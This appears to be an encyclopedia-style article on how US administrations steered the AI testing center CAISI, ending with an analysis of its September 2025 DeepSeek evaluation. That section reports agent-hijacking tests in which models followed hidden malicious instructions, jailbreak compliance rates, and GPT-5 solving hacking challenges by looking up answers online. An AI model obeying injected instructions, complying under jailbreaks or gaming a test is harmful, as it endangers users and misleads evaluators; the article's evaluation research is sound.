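# Political direction of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's evaluations in 2025

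## What CAISI is and how officials could steer an evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's body for testing advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, and it began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it new assignments, including looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Those assignments determined much of what the center would study. It is hard to tell whether politicians can also determine what it finds, because an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how easily people can misuse it) involves many small choices that outsiders rarely see.

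By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed a wider switch in federal vocabulary, which Terrill (2026) described in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Most of the disputed evaluations came out under the name CAISI.

### From safety institute to CAISI

NIST has worked on measurement science and technical standards for more than 120 years. It does not license AI models or fine the companies that make them. Its influence depends on others trusting its measurements. That is one reason a government might put AI testing there, and why political pressure on the tests would matter.

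The safety institute had a politically chosen agenda from the start. It grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in the autumn of 2023, which gave the Commerce Department new duties. Within days, the department announced a body within NIST to carry them out (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Its main job was to evaluate the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for safety testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the first director, Elizabeth Kelly (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). In 2024 Raimondo also published the institute's goals, which the department presented as its approach "under President Biden's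 leadership" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

The institute needed a developer's consent to test a model before its release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding in which they promised the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The American and British institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the end of the year.

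On June 3, 2025, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced the change to CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. But the center stayed within NIST and kept both the voluntary agreements and the job of testing for dangerous capabilities. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in November 2026 matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

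The President appoints both the Secretary of Commerce and the Under Secretary for Standards and Technology, who reports to the Secretary and serves as director of NIST. The head of CAISI reports to the NIST director. NIST director Arvind Raman has also been acting head of CAISI since July 2026, when Chris Fall resigned as the center's director after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. A second chain of command now bypasses NIST. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center in about April 2026: Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House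 to report to them. Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account in November and described the reporting arrangement as informal, in a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The center, which the Associated Press calls an independent division of the Commerce Department, is independent only by custom, if at all. A secretary's announcement was enough to remake the institute in 2025, and nobody in the chain of command has a fixed term like the one that protects a Federal Reserve governor. A draft bill the House Science Committee (2026) prepared in June would establish a center of this kind by law but still place it under the Secretary and the Under Secretary.

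### One evaluation, step by step

The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI is a useful example because it predates the change of administration and the institutes' technical report (2024) covers every stage in detail, from the choice of model to the write-up.

Someone first has to pick a model. In this case it was one that Anthropic was about to release, and the testers had access for a limited period under the August 2024 agreement. Testing an open-weight model requires no such agreement, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The Chinese models that CAISI later tested include open-weight ones.

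The next choice is the property to measure. The institutes took four: help with biological research, skill at hacking, skill at software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They tested nothing about political slant or censorship. (US AISI and UK AISI (2024) dropped safeguards from the list when they tested o1 in December.)

Each property then needs a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For hacking, the American team used 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. For biology, it used part of LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Scores from human experts were also available for comparison. Government staff don't have to write the benchmark. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with the center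 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

A score of 30% means little on its own, so evaluators also choose reference models for comparison. The institutes compared the new model with the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The new model would have looked more impressive against weaker models and less impressive against stronger ones.

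The scoring rule can change a model's score considerably. On many tasks the institutes used Pass@N, the fraction of tasks that a model solves in at least one of N attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. If *p* is 10%, that chance is 10% with one attempt and about 65% with ten. The institutes gave every model the same number of attempts and the same message budget, regardless of price. Equal spending would have given cheaper models more attempts.

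Before the full run, staff did preliminary runs on a "development set" of tasks, read through the results for problems that might be holding the model back, and adjusted the prompts and the software environment. They made many of these adjustments with Anthropic's two models in mind, and they warned that this could produce "arbitrary performance differences between models". They tuned the setup because testers who want to learn whether a new model is dangerous need to see it at its best. The same tuning would be a defect in a ranking of rival products, and the institutes told readers not to treat the comparison as one.

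In the analysis, evaluators turn scores into a finding. NIST's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that the new model solved 13 of the American team's 40 hacking challenges (32.5%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). The institutes reported uncertainty as one standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes in 40, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, much larger than the 2.5-point gap between the models. The British team used a different set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and got the opposite order at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, where the new model solved 36% and the best reference model 29%.

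So the same model trailed its best rival in one government's hacking test and led in the other's. An official could have gotten either result by choosing the benchmark. The biology results also depended on method. Without external tools, the model fell well short of human experts on most of the question sets, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Error bars don't capture this, because they mainly reflect chance variation in which tasks were included, not the effect of a different prompt, tool or reference model.

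The last steps are review and release. Staff checked the results, fixed a few bugs in the tasks, and shared initial findings with Anthropic before the model came out on October 22, 2024. The public report followed four weeks later. It opens with a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether the model is safe to release. The British institute withheld its biology findings, saying only that it was not publishing them "at this time".

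### Four kinds of control

Politicians could intervene at any of these steps, but the form of the intervention and the evidence it leaves depend on the step.

Control of the agenda is the power to decide which models and which properties the staff test. It is the easiest kind of control to prove, since officials usually announce it. Executive orders, secretaries' statements, work plans and lists of completed evaluations are good evidence of it. For example, in work-plan slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed tracking the strategic competition between the US and China among CAISI's focus areas. None of this is evidence about whether the center's numbers are accurate.

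Control of method covers the tests, the reference models and the scoring rules. The clearest proof would be an instruction from senior officials to make or avoid a particular comparison. Weaker evidence would be departures from the center's earlier practice that have no technical reason and keep favoring the same side. If outside researchers got a different ranking using other reasonable settings, that would be only slight evidence. The hacking results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed in this way, and nobody has suggested that politics was involved. Such a disagreement shows that the finding is fragile, but proving political control would require connecting the choice of settings to an official. In an intermediate case, staff might guess what their superiors want and choose settings accordingly, which would tilt a report as surely as an order would but leave no written instruction as evidence.

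Control of results means changing the measurements themselves or the conclusions that staff drew from them. Evidence could come from drafts that differ from the published version after a political appointee's review, test logs that do not match the published scores, or employees' testimony. A summary that claims much more than its data support would be a reason to look for such evidence, though staff can also overstate findings without being ordered to. Outsiders can also repeat the test with the same method and see whether they get the same scores. This is close to impossible for a company's unreleased model, but anyone with enough computing power can try it on an open-weight model if the center has published its tasks and prompts. Invented scores for a downloadable Chinese model would therefore be among the easiest to expose, though officials might be most tempted to invent findings against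 a Chinese company.

Officials who control publication decide what the public reads, when, and in what words. Possible signs of political direction include a finished evaluation that never appears, a delay that benefits someone, or a press release that is harsher or milder than the technical report behind it. A missing report is weak evidence on its own, because a government may withhold findings to protect a company's secrets or to avoid helping someone build a weapon, and a small staff may simply be late. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The halt was not total, since NIST's list of the center's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-August. The White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing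 frontier models in August but had not released it by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Selective publication can mislead as badly as falsification. Suppose two models are equally good and staff compare them on ten benchmarks. Chance will put each model ahead on about five. If an official releases only the results that favor one model, that model will look better on every published benchmark, even though every figure is correct. An outsider cannot detect this without knowing which tests the staff ran, and a published report need not list them all.

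The case for letting an elected government set the agenda is that the center cannot test everything, and elections exist partly to settle which risks should come first. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets according to the Associated Press. Whether Chinese models deserve more of that money than, say, biological risks from American ones depends on what people value and fear. Biden's appointees made such choices too. Voters can see the priorities and object if they dislike them.

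A model's score on a fixed test does not depend on who won the last election. An official who alters it takes away information that voters, other agencies and the official's own colleagues need to judge the policy. The Associated Press describes critics who fear that findings could be "altered or muted". Officials can sometimes have a respectable reason to mute findings, which is control of publication, but never to alter them, which is control of results.

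An agenda can also mislead readers. If a government looks for security flaws only in foreign models, every report may be accurate, and readers may still conclude that domestic models are safer, which nobody has tested. But an agenda is at least visible, so others can run the missing tests. Control of method is harder to classify. A president can reasonably ask how Chinese models compare with American ones. But if an appointee picks the American model and the benchmark because the outcome is already known, the test is no longer meant to find out how they compare, even though staff may run it honestly and report it in full.

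## What the administration told CAISI to do in 2025

The administration set CAISI's work in 2025 mostly through public documents: an executive order in January, the Commerce Secretary's statement in June, and the White House's AI Action Plan in July. In March, the press revealed a fourth document, a research agreement for the center's outside partners. The three published documents name many subjects to evaluate but no benchmark, reference model or scoring rule. They are strong evidence that the administration controlled the agenda, but they leave the choice of methods to the staff, or to whatever officials told the staff in private. A few passages also assume part of the answer to the question they tell CAISI to study.

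### The January order and the March agreement

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in his first week and replaced it on January 23 with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The new order's stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required Trump's advisers on science, national security, and AI and cryptocurrency to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The same advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

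The order does not mention NIST or the safety institute, but the institute had grown out of Biden's order, so its work fell within the review. The review gave the President's advisers a say in the institute's future, though the order contained no instructions for its staff on how to test models.

The order's statement of purpose also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order defines only "artificial intelligence" and doesn't explain this phrase, so lower-level officials would have to decide what counted as bias. GovTech pointed out at the time that the phrase's meaning was unclear, and Fortune (2025) noted that the order did not name the existing policies it described as holding back innovation.

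In March the phrase appeared in a research contract between the safety institute and members of its consortium. The consortium had more than 200 outside organizations at its launch in February 2024 and developed methods for evaluating AI systems and making them safer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a member (FAS 2024). Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. Wired reported on a revised version in an article that also ran as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. The new text no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. The institute instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", the last words of which come from the January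 order. The revised agreement also dropped the goals of developing tools to trace where content came from and labeling synthetic content. Fast Feed's summary of the Wired article adds that the new agreement emphasized "putting America first".

A request to reduce ideological bias presupposes that models have some, just as a consortium for improving AI safety presupposed that safety needed improving. Both are research goals, not findings. The agreement applied to outside partners and not to the government staff who score the institute's tests, so its influence on evaluations would be indirect, through the organizations willing to sign and the tools they chose to build. In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) wrote that the directive had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners, and that it raised questions about how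 Republican priorities could shape AI evaluation at an agency that has long guarded its apolitical reputation.

### Lutnick's six tasks

When Howard Lutnick created CAISI in June, the U.S. Department of Commerce published six tasks for it:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
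- Assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people use foreign ones, and where the international competition stands.
- Look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors (hidden behaviors that a secret trigger sets off).
- Develop methods and run tests with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office.
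- Represent US interests abroad, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

The first five tasks don't dictate what CAISI finds. The sixth is advocacy, which can conflict with the others. If CAISI reported a serious danger in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the report to justify restricting it, and CAISI's job would then be to argue against the restriction. Staff could feel that conflict without any instruction from their superiors.

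A strict reading of "demonstrable" would rule out looking for dangers nobody had already found, even though evaluations are one of the main ways to demonstrate a risk. The phrase "such as" allows a looser reading.

Lutnick's reasons were that AI could strengthen the economy and national security, and that earlier restrictions had held innovators back. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published through the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to stop using security standards to limit innovators and to hold their systems to security standards. In a second piece a month later, Carvao saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, saw mostly continuity. Its announcement, *Commerce Transforms Center for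 AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), contains a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

The advocacy group was largely right about dangerous capabilities. Hacking and biology stayed on the list. The list no longer included skill at AI development, which the safety institute had tested in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although a general comparison of capabilities could include it.

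The June list dropped other subjects. The safety institute's founding duties had included standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and the list has no equivalent. According to the news report *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, the institute had also published draft guidelines near the end of Biden's term that covered child sexual abuse material and biological weapons. Of those two, Lutnick's examples include only biological weapons. Fairness, which had just been removed from the consortium agreement, is also missing. The main additions were the work on adversaries' systems and the diplomatic role.

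Some work on synthetic media remained at NIST. The Action Plan asked the agency to consider turning an existing deepfake evaluation program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline. The purpose was to help courts deal with fake evidence, which is narrower than helping the public recognize AI-generated content.

### The Action Plan's CAISI clauses

The administration released the AI Action Plan on July 23, as the January order's deadline expired. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in it. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), 17 of the recommended actions name CAISI, and two of those are identical.

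NIST, at least, treats the AI Action Plan's recommendations as assignments, though the word "recommended" sounds optional. On its website, NIST writes that the plan "tasked" the agency with several actions. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, wrote that the plan's value would depend on what later executive orders and agencies did with it.

The table lists the clauses in the plan's order. A dash means that the clause contains nothing about publication.

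| Verb | Object | Lead body | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct research, publish | Evaluations of Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points | Commerce Department, through CAISI | "as appropriate" |
| Prioritize, collect, distribute | Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | No single lead; CAISI is one of five participants | — |
| Launch | A program on interpretability, control and robustness | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | — |
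| Coordinate | A hackathon to test AI systems, including for security flaws | No single lead; CAISI is one of several participants | — |
| Publish | Guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | Unqualified |
| Convene | Meetings on building evaluations, at least twice a year | CAISI | — |
| Collaborate | Work with American developers to protect their AI from hackers and insiders | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | — |
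| Create | Technical standards for high-security data centers | Defense, intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI | — |
| Establish | A center for sharing information on AI security threats | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the national cyber director | — |
| Publish | An intelligence-community standard on AI assurance | Director of National Intelligence, consulting Defense and CAISI | Unqualified |
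| Partner | Work with industry to include AI in incident-response standards and practice | NIST, including CAISI | — |
| Modify | Federal cyber-incident playbooks, so that security chiefs consult CAISI and others | None named | — |
| Evaluate | Frontier systems for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers | CAISI, with expert agencies | — |
| Evaluate, assess | Security flaws and malign foreign influence from adversaries' AI; US and foreign capabilities; adoption; competition | CAISI, with national security agencies | — |
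| Prioritize | Recruitment of leading AI researchers | None named | — |
| Build, maintain, update | National-security evaluations (the duplicated clause) | None named; CAISI, security agencies and research institutions collaborate | — |

Most of these clauses contain no claim about a model for the staff to confirm. Eleven are requests for intelligence, programs, meetings, standards, staff or cooperation. The duplicated clause calls for tests, and the hackathon clause lists four properties to examine (transparency, effectiveness, use control and security vulnerabilities), but neither specifies what the results should be. The wording could matter in the other three, which assign CAISI evaluations to lead.

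The clause on national-security risks in frontier models leaves the most open about what CAISI will find. It names the dangers to look for, chiefly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but the plan's introduction to it says only that the most powerful systems "may" pose novel risks. The plan's case for testing American models is that they are likely to show what adversaries will soon have. Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, was "particularly excited" about this section, which is the closest part of the plan to the safety institute's old work. The clause doesn't tell CAISI to publish anything, so officials could keep a worrying result about an American model private without disobeying it.

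The second clause, on adversaries' systems, repeats two of Lutnick's June tasks almost word for word. Its security wording is cautious, referring to "potential" vulnerabilities and the "possibility" of backdoors, so a report that found no backdoor would satisfy it. Officials decide which countries count as adversaries, but that is control over what CAISI evaluates, not what it finds.

The plan is less careful about capabilities. It calls for CAISI to assess American and adversary systems and the state of the competition, but a few lines earlier it states that "America currently leads on AI capabilities", so the White House had answered part of the question before CAISI began. The claim may well have been true in July 2025, and most people in the field would probably have accepted it. Still, a CAISI report that put a Chinese model ahead would have contradicted the President's plan and disappointed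 American companies, and CAISI's staff would have known that.

The security assignment is also lopsided, because CAISI is to look for flaws and hidden behavior in adversaries' systems, but no matching clause names American ones. Two other clauses narrow this gap. The plan counts "novel security vulnerabilities" among the national-security risks of frontier models, and the hackathon could test models from any country. But neither clause requires CAISI to run the same security test on an American and a Chinese model.

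### The clause on Communist Party talking points

Lutnick's June list did not specifically mention the opinions that Chinese models express, though "malign foreign influence" might have covered them. The Action Plan made them a separate assignment, listed apart from the security work under a heading about free speech and American values. The official reason is that AI will influence how people learn, work and follow the news, so freedom of expression must be part of its design. The neighboring clause requires agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Trump turned that rule into an order on "woke AI" the same day. At the signing, he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025).

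Read literally, the clause leaves open how far a model agrees with the party's talking points, but few people expected the answer to be "hardly at all". *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order* (Bellan, 2025) reports that Western researchers had already noticed that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms dodged questions critical of the party, and that US officials had confirmed that the models reflected Beijing's positions. It adds that OpenAI and other American companies had used such findings to argue for fast development with little regulation. So the government had in effect already announced the general result, and an influential industry stood to gain if the evaluation repeated it.

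Even if evaluators expect Chinese models to repeat propaganda, it can still be worth measuring how often they do it, on which topics, in which languages, and whether they still do it when someone downloads them and runs them outside China. The clause allows CAISI to make these measurements but doesn't require it to.

The plan's instruction covers only Chinese models, so evaluators need not include an American model for comparison. It also leaves the list of talking points to whoever designs the test. These gaps make the choice of method unusually important. For example, the Chinese Communist Party often says that "China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty," which is true. Depending on the list, a model that repeats this will look either compliant or well informed. If evaluators include true statements and test only Chinese models, even a neutral model would get a bad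 score. The score will measure something close to propaganda if they choose only false or hotly disputed statements and put the same questions to American models.

This is also the only CAISI clause that gives explicit discretion over publishing evaluations. The phrase "as appropriate" is weak evidence of an intent to suppress anything, because it is common in government documents and the same plan uses it about sharing information on AI vulnerabilities with companies. But it does allow selective release. The Commerce Department leads this work "through" CAISI, and its officials could publish an embarrassing evaluation of one Chinese model and withhold a milder one of another without violating the text. CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek was the first published result of the China clauses.

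### The order to revise NIST's risk framework

One clause in the same part of the plan does dictate an answer. It directs NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The clause doesn't name CAISI.

The framework is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023 after a public request for information, three workshops and two drafts open to comment. The clause specifies the edit instead of leaving such a process to settle whether those three subjects belong in a guide to AI risk. An equivalent instruction from a politician about an evaluation would be control of results or of publication. The comparison is limited because the framework is advice and contains no measurements, and NIST's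 Information Technology Laboratory, rather than CAISI, leads the work on it. Governments also often revise their advice to the public. But the clause shows that in 2025 the White House was willing to tell NIST what a technical document must leave out.

The administration's general reason, given by Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, was that Americans will adopt AI widely only if it is objective, according to Briefly's digest *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. The digest also reports a complaint among Trump's supporters that safety guardrails end up censoring conservative views. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The clause's drafters either had not checked the framework or had a companion document in mind.

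It is less clear whether the framework mentions the other two subjects. Its summary refers to harm to "the environment, and the planet" and to AI systems that worsen "inequitable" outcomes. Whether an editor would cut these phrases depends on how broadly they read the clause.

NIST seems not to have finished the revision by autumn 2026. In June, NIST described the *AI Risk Management Framework* as "being revised" on its web page and still offered the 2023 version for download. In August, NIST's AI resource center still had the old text on its website, below a note that quoted the clause and described a new version as "in progress". NIST has not publicly explained why the work has taken more than a year. Either ordinary slowness or staff reluctance could explain the delay.

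Other parts of the plan also progressed. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a workshop on responding to AI incidents, and in November the agency published the findings, which it attributed to the plan (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Also in May, NIST relaunched the consortium as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop traced the change to the plan's call for measurement science that would "promote the development of AI" and described it as another step away from safety. But NIST promised that much of the earlier work would continue. One of the new task groups deals with bias effects and other limitations of generative AI, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), and NIST restarted the old group on chemical and biological security. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

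NIST can change its vocabulary quickly when it has to. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence". By the next afternoon, NIST's main web page on AI was titled "Super intelligence", though the AI Risk Management Framework on that page kept its old name.

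## The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On September 30, 2025, ten weeks after the AI Action Plan, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer. It consisted of a long technical report and a short press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Nobody has produced evidence that an official altered the measurements, and several of the gaps between American and Chinese models were too wide to be due to chance. The presentation is more suspect, because the release omits the report's caveats and some results more favorable to DeepSeek, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew conclusions that the tests could not support.

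### Models, settings and benchmarks

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1, the most capable of the three. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted that DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2, in the week of the report, too late for the tests.

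Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using the developers' online services. This was a careful choice for the Chinese models, because it kept any filters on DeepSeek's own website from affecting the results. But CAISI cannot have done the same with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose weights outsiders cannot download. Customers normally reach those models through a company's servers, where the company can add filters. The security tests may therefore have compared DeepSeek models without added filters to American models that had them.

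Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance. Tom's Hardware listed SWE-bench Verified and Breakpoint for software engineering, MMLU-Pro and GPQA for general knowledge, and three mathematics contests. Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges, tested some cybersecurity skills. These tests are public, so outsiders can repeat them. CAISI built other, private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. It also developed a test of Chinese censorship, since no standard one existed.

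The DeepSeek evaluation was meant to rank models, unlike the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an uneven setup would do more damage. CAISI's scores differed from those that developers had reported for their own models, especially in software engineering, where the developers' scores tended to be higher. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the researchers attributed the differences to variations in agent software, token budgets, tools and datasets, and partly to chance. Such a difference can mean that a developer made its model look better than it was or that the testers' setup held the model back. NIST reported that when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a version of GPQA.

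The table shows the main results. The jailbreak rates and the comparisons in the second column come from NIST's release. The other rates come from Ticong's and Daily Security Review's accounts of the full report. A dash marks a number that appears in none of these three sources.

| Property | Comparison in the release | Absolute rates | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Cybench) | Best US model solves "over 20% more tasks" | GPT-5 74%, V3.1 40% | 40 |
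| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | The same statement | US models 63–67%, V3.1 55% | — |
| Cost at similar performance | One US model 35% cheaper than V3.1 | — | 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | Stealing login codes: R1 37%, US models 4%. Phishing emails: V3.1 48%, leading US model 0% | — |
| Compliance under a jailbreak | DeepSeek "far more susceptible" | R1-0528 94%, US models 8% | — |
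| Party narratives | DeepSeek echoed four times as many | V3.1 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, US models 2–3% | 190 questions |

### Performance

"Over 20% more tasks" is accurate for software engineering as a relative figure, since 67% is about 22% more than 55%. But it sounds like a gap of 20 percentage points, and the gap was 12 points at most. GPT-5 solved 85% more of the hacking challenges than V3.1, so the phrase understates its lead there.

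The gap in hacking scores is also too large to be luck. Each Cybench score comes from one attempt at each of 40 challenges, so its standard error is 7 to 8 percentage points. The difference between the scores was 34 points, with a standard error of about 10 points if the scores are treated as independent.

In a separate analysis of test transcripts, NIST found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge illegitimately, by looking up the solution online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if the published score came from those runs, removing three solved challenges out of 40 would lower it by 7.5 points and leave most of the gap. The center published the analysis even though it embarrassed an American company.

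DeepSeek did much better in other subjects. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes the Chinese models as nearly equal to the American ones on science questions and mathematical problems, and notes a large improvement from earlier DeepSeek models to later ones. The release contains neither point. It says that the best American model won on "almost every benchmark", which is compatible with near equality in some subjects because the margins could be small.

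### Cost, and how the reference model decides it

CAISI compared the total cost of completing tasks rather than the price per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but once CAISI counted retries and tool calls, GPT-5-mini cost about 35% less on average than V3.1 while matching or beating its performance, according to Ticong. DeepSeek may still have been cheaper on some of the 13 benchmarks.

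CAISI paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to compare models of similar ability. The report explains this choice and acknowledges its limits, according to Daily Security Review. A different choice could have reversed the result, even with accurate numbers. Suppose V3.1 completes a batch of tasks for $1.00, a small American model does equally well for $0.65, and a large American model does better for $3.00. An agency could truthfully announce either that DeepSeek costs more than an American model of equal ability or that it costs a third as much as the best American model.

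NIST's release compares DeepSeek's performance with that of the best American model and its cost with that of GPT-5-mini. At the invented prices above, a press officer in Beijing could swap the two American models and announce that V3.1 performs about as well as one and costs far less than the other. CAISI's pairing is more useful to most buyers, who want the cheapest model that can do the job. It would mislead only readers who thought the cheap American model and the top-scoring one were the same.

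The finding was soon out of date. DeepSeek cut its official prices by more than 50% with its newer models, with no loss of performance, according to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis cited in *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*, a news story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. At half the old price, V3.1's batch in the example would cost $0.50, and DeepSeek would be 23% cheaper than the small American model. CAISI could hardly have tested models that came out as it was finishing, but within days a reader relying on its release could have chosen the wrong supplier. The center did later publish a cost result that favored DeepSeek. In its 2026 evaluation, NIST found V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

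### Agent hijacking and jailbreaks

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as an email account or a web browser. Agent hijacking means making it follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes. According to NIST, CAISI measured this with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that the center had already used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent works on an ordinary task in a simulated environment, and testers record how often it follows the hidden instructions instead.

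CAISI based its headline figure on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models and therefore the choice most favorable to DeepSeek. The model was still 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The release contains no average rates, so the factor of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The rates for particular attacks suggest a serious weakness, but they are for R1 and V3.1, so they cannot be used to check the headline figure. No ratio can be calculated for the phishing test because the leading American model never complied, which makes its rate zero.

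The American frontier models in this comparison were GPT-5 and Opus 4. The full report also covers gpt-oss, but CAISI claimed only that it was at least as resistant to hijacking as every DeepSeek model, which is a much weaker claim than a twelvefold difference. The release omits the gpt-oss comparison, although gpt-oss is the relevant American alternative for a company that wants to run a model on its own servers, which it cannot do with GPT-5 or Opus 4.

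In a later post on hijacking, NIST described the DeepSeek models as "more vulnerable than leading U.S. models" and gave examples of what hijacked agents had done. The post had none of the September release's alarmed tone.

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. CAISI applied a well-known jailbreak to openly malicious requests, in areas such as hacking and harmful biology, and counted how often each model complied. Ticong reported rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, which differ somewhat from those in the release. The release's average of 94% cannot come from results that are all higher, so Ticong's ranges probably cover other DeepSeek models or particular kinds of request. Either way, the difference between DeepSeek and the American models is too large to be due to chance at any plausible sample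 size.

This time gpt-oss clearly behaved like the other American models. According to the full report, the DeepSeek models helped with most of the malicious requests, while the American models, including open-weight ones, did not. Filters on company servers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, since gpt-oss can run without them.

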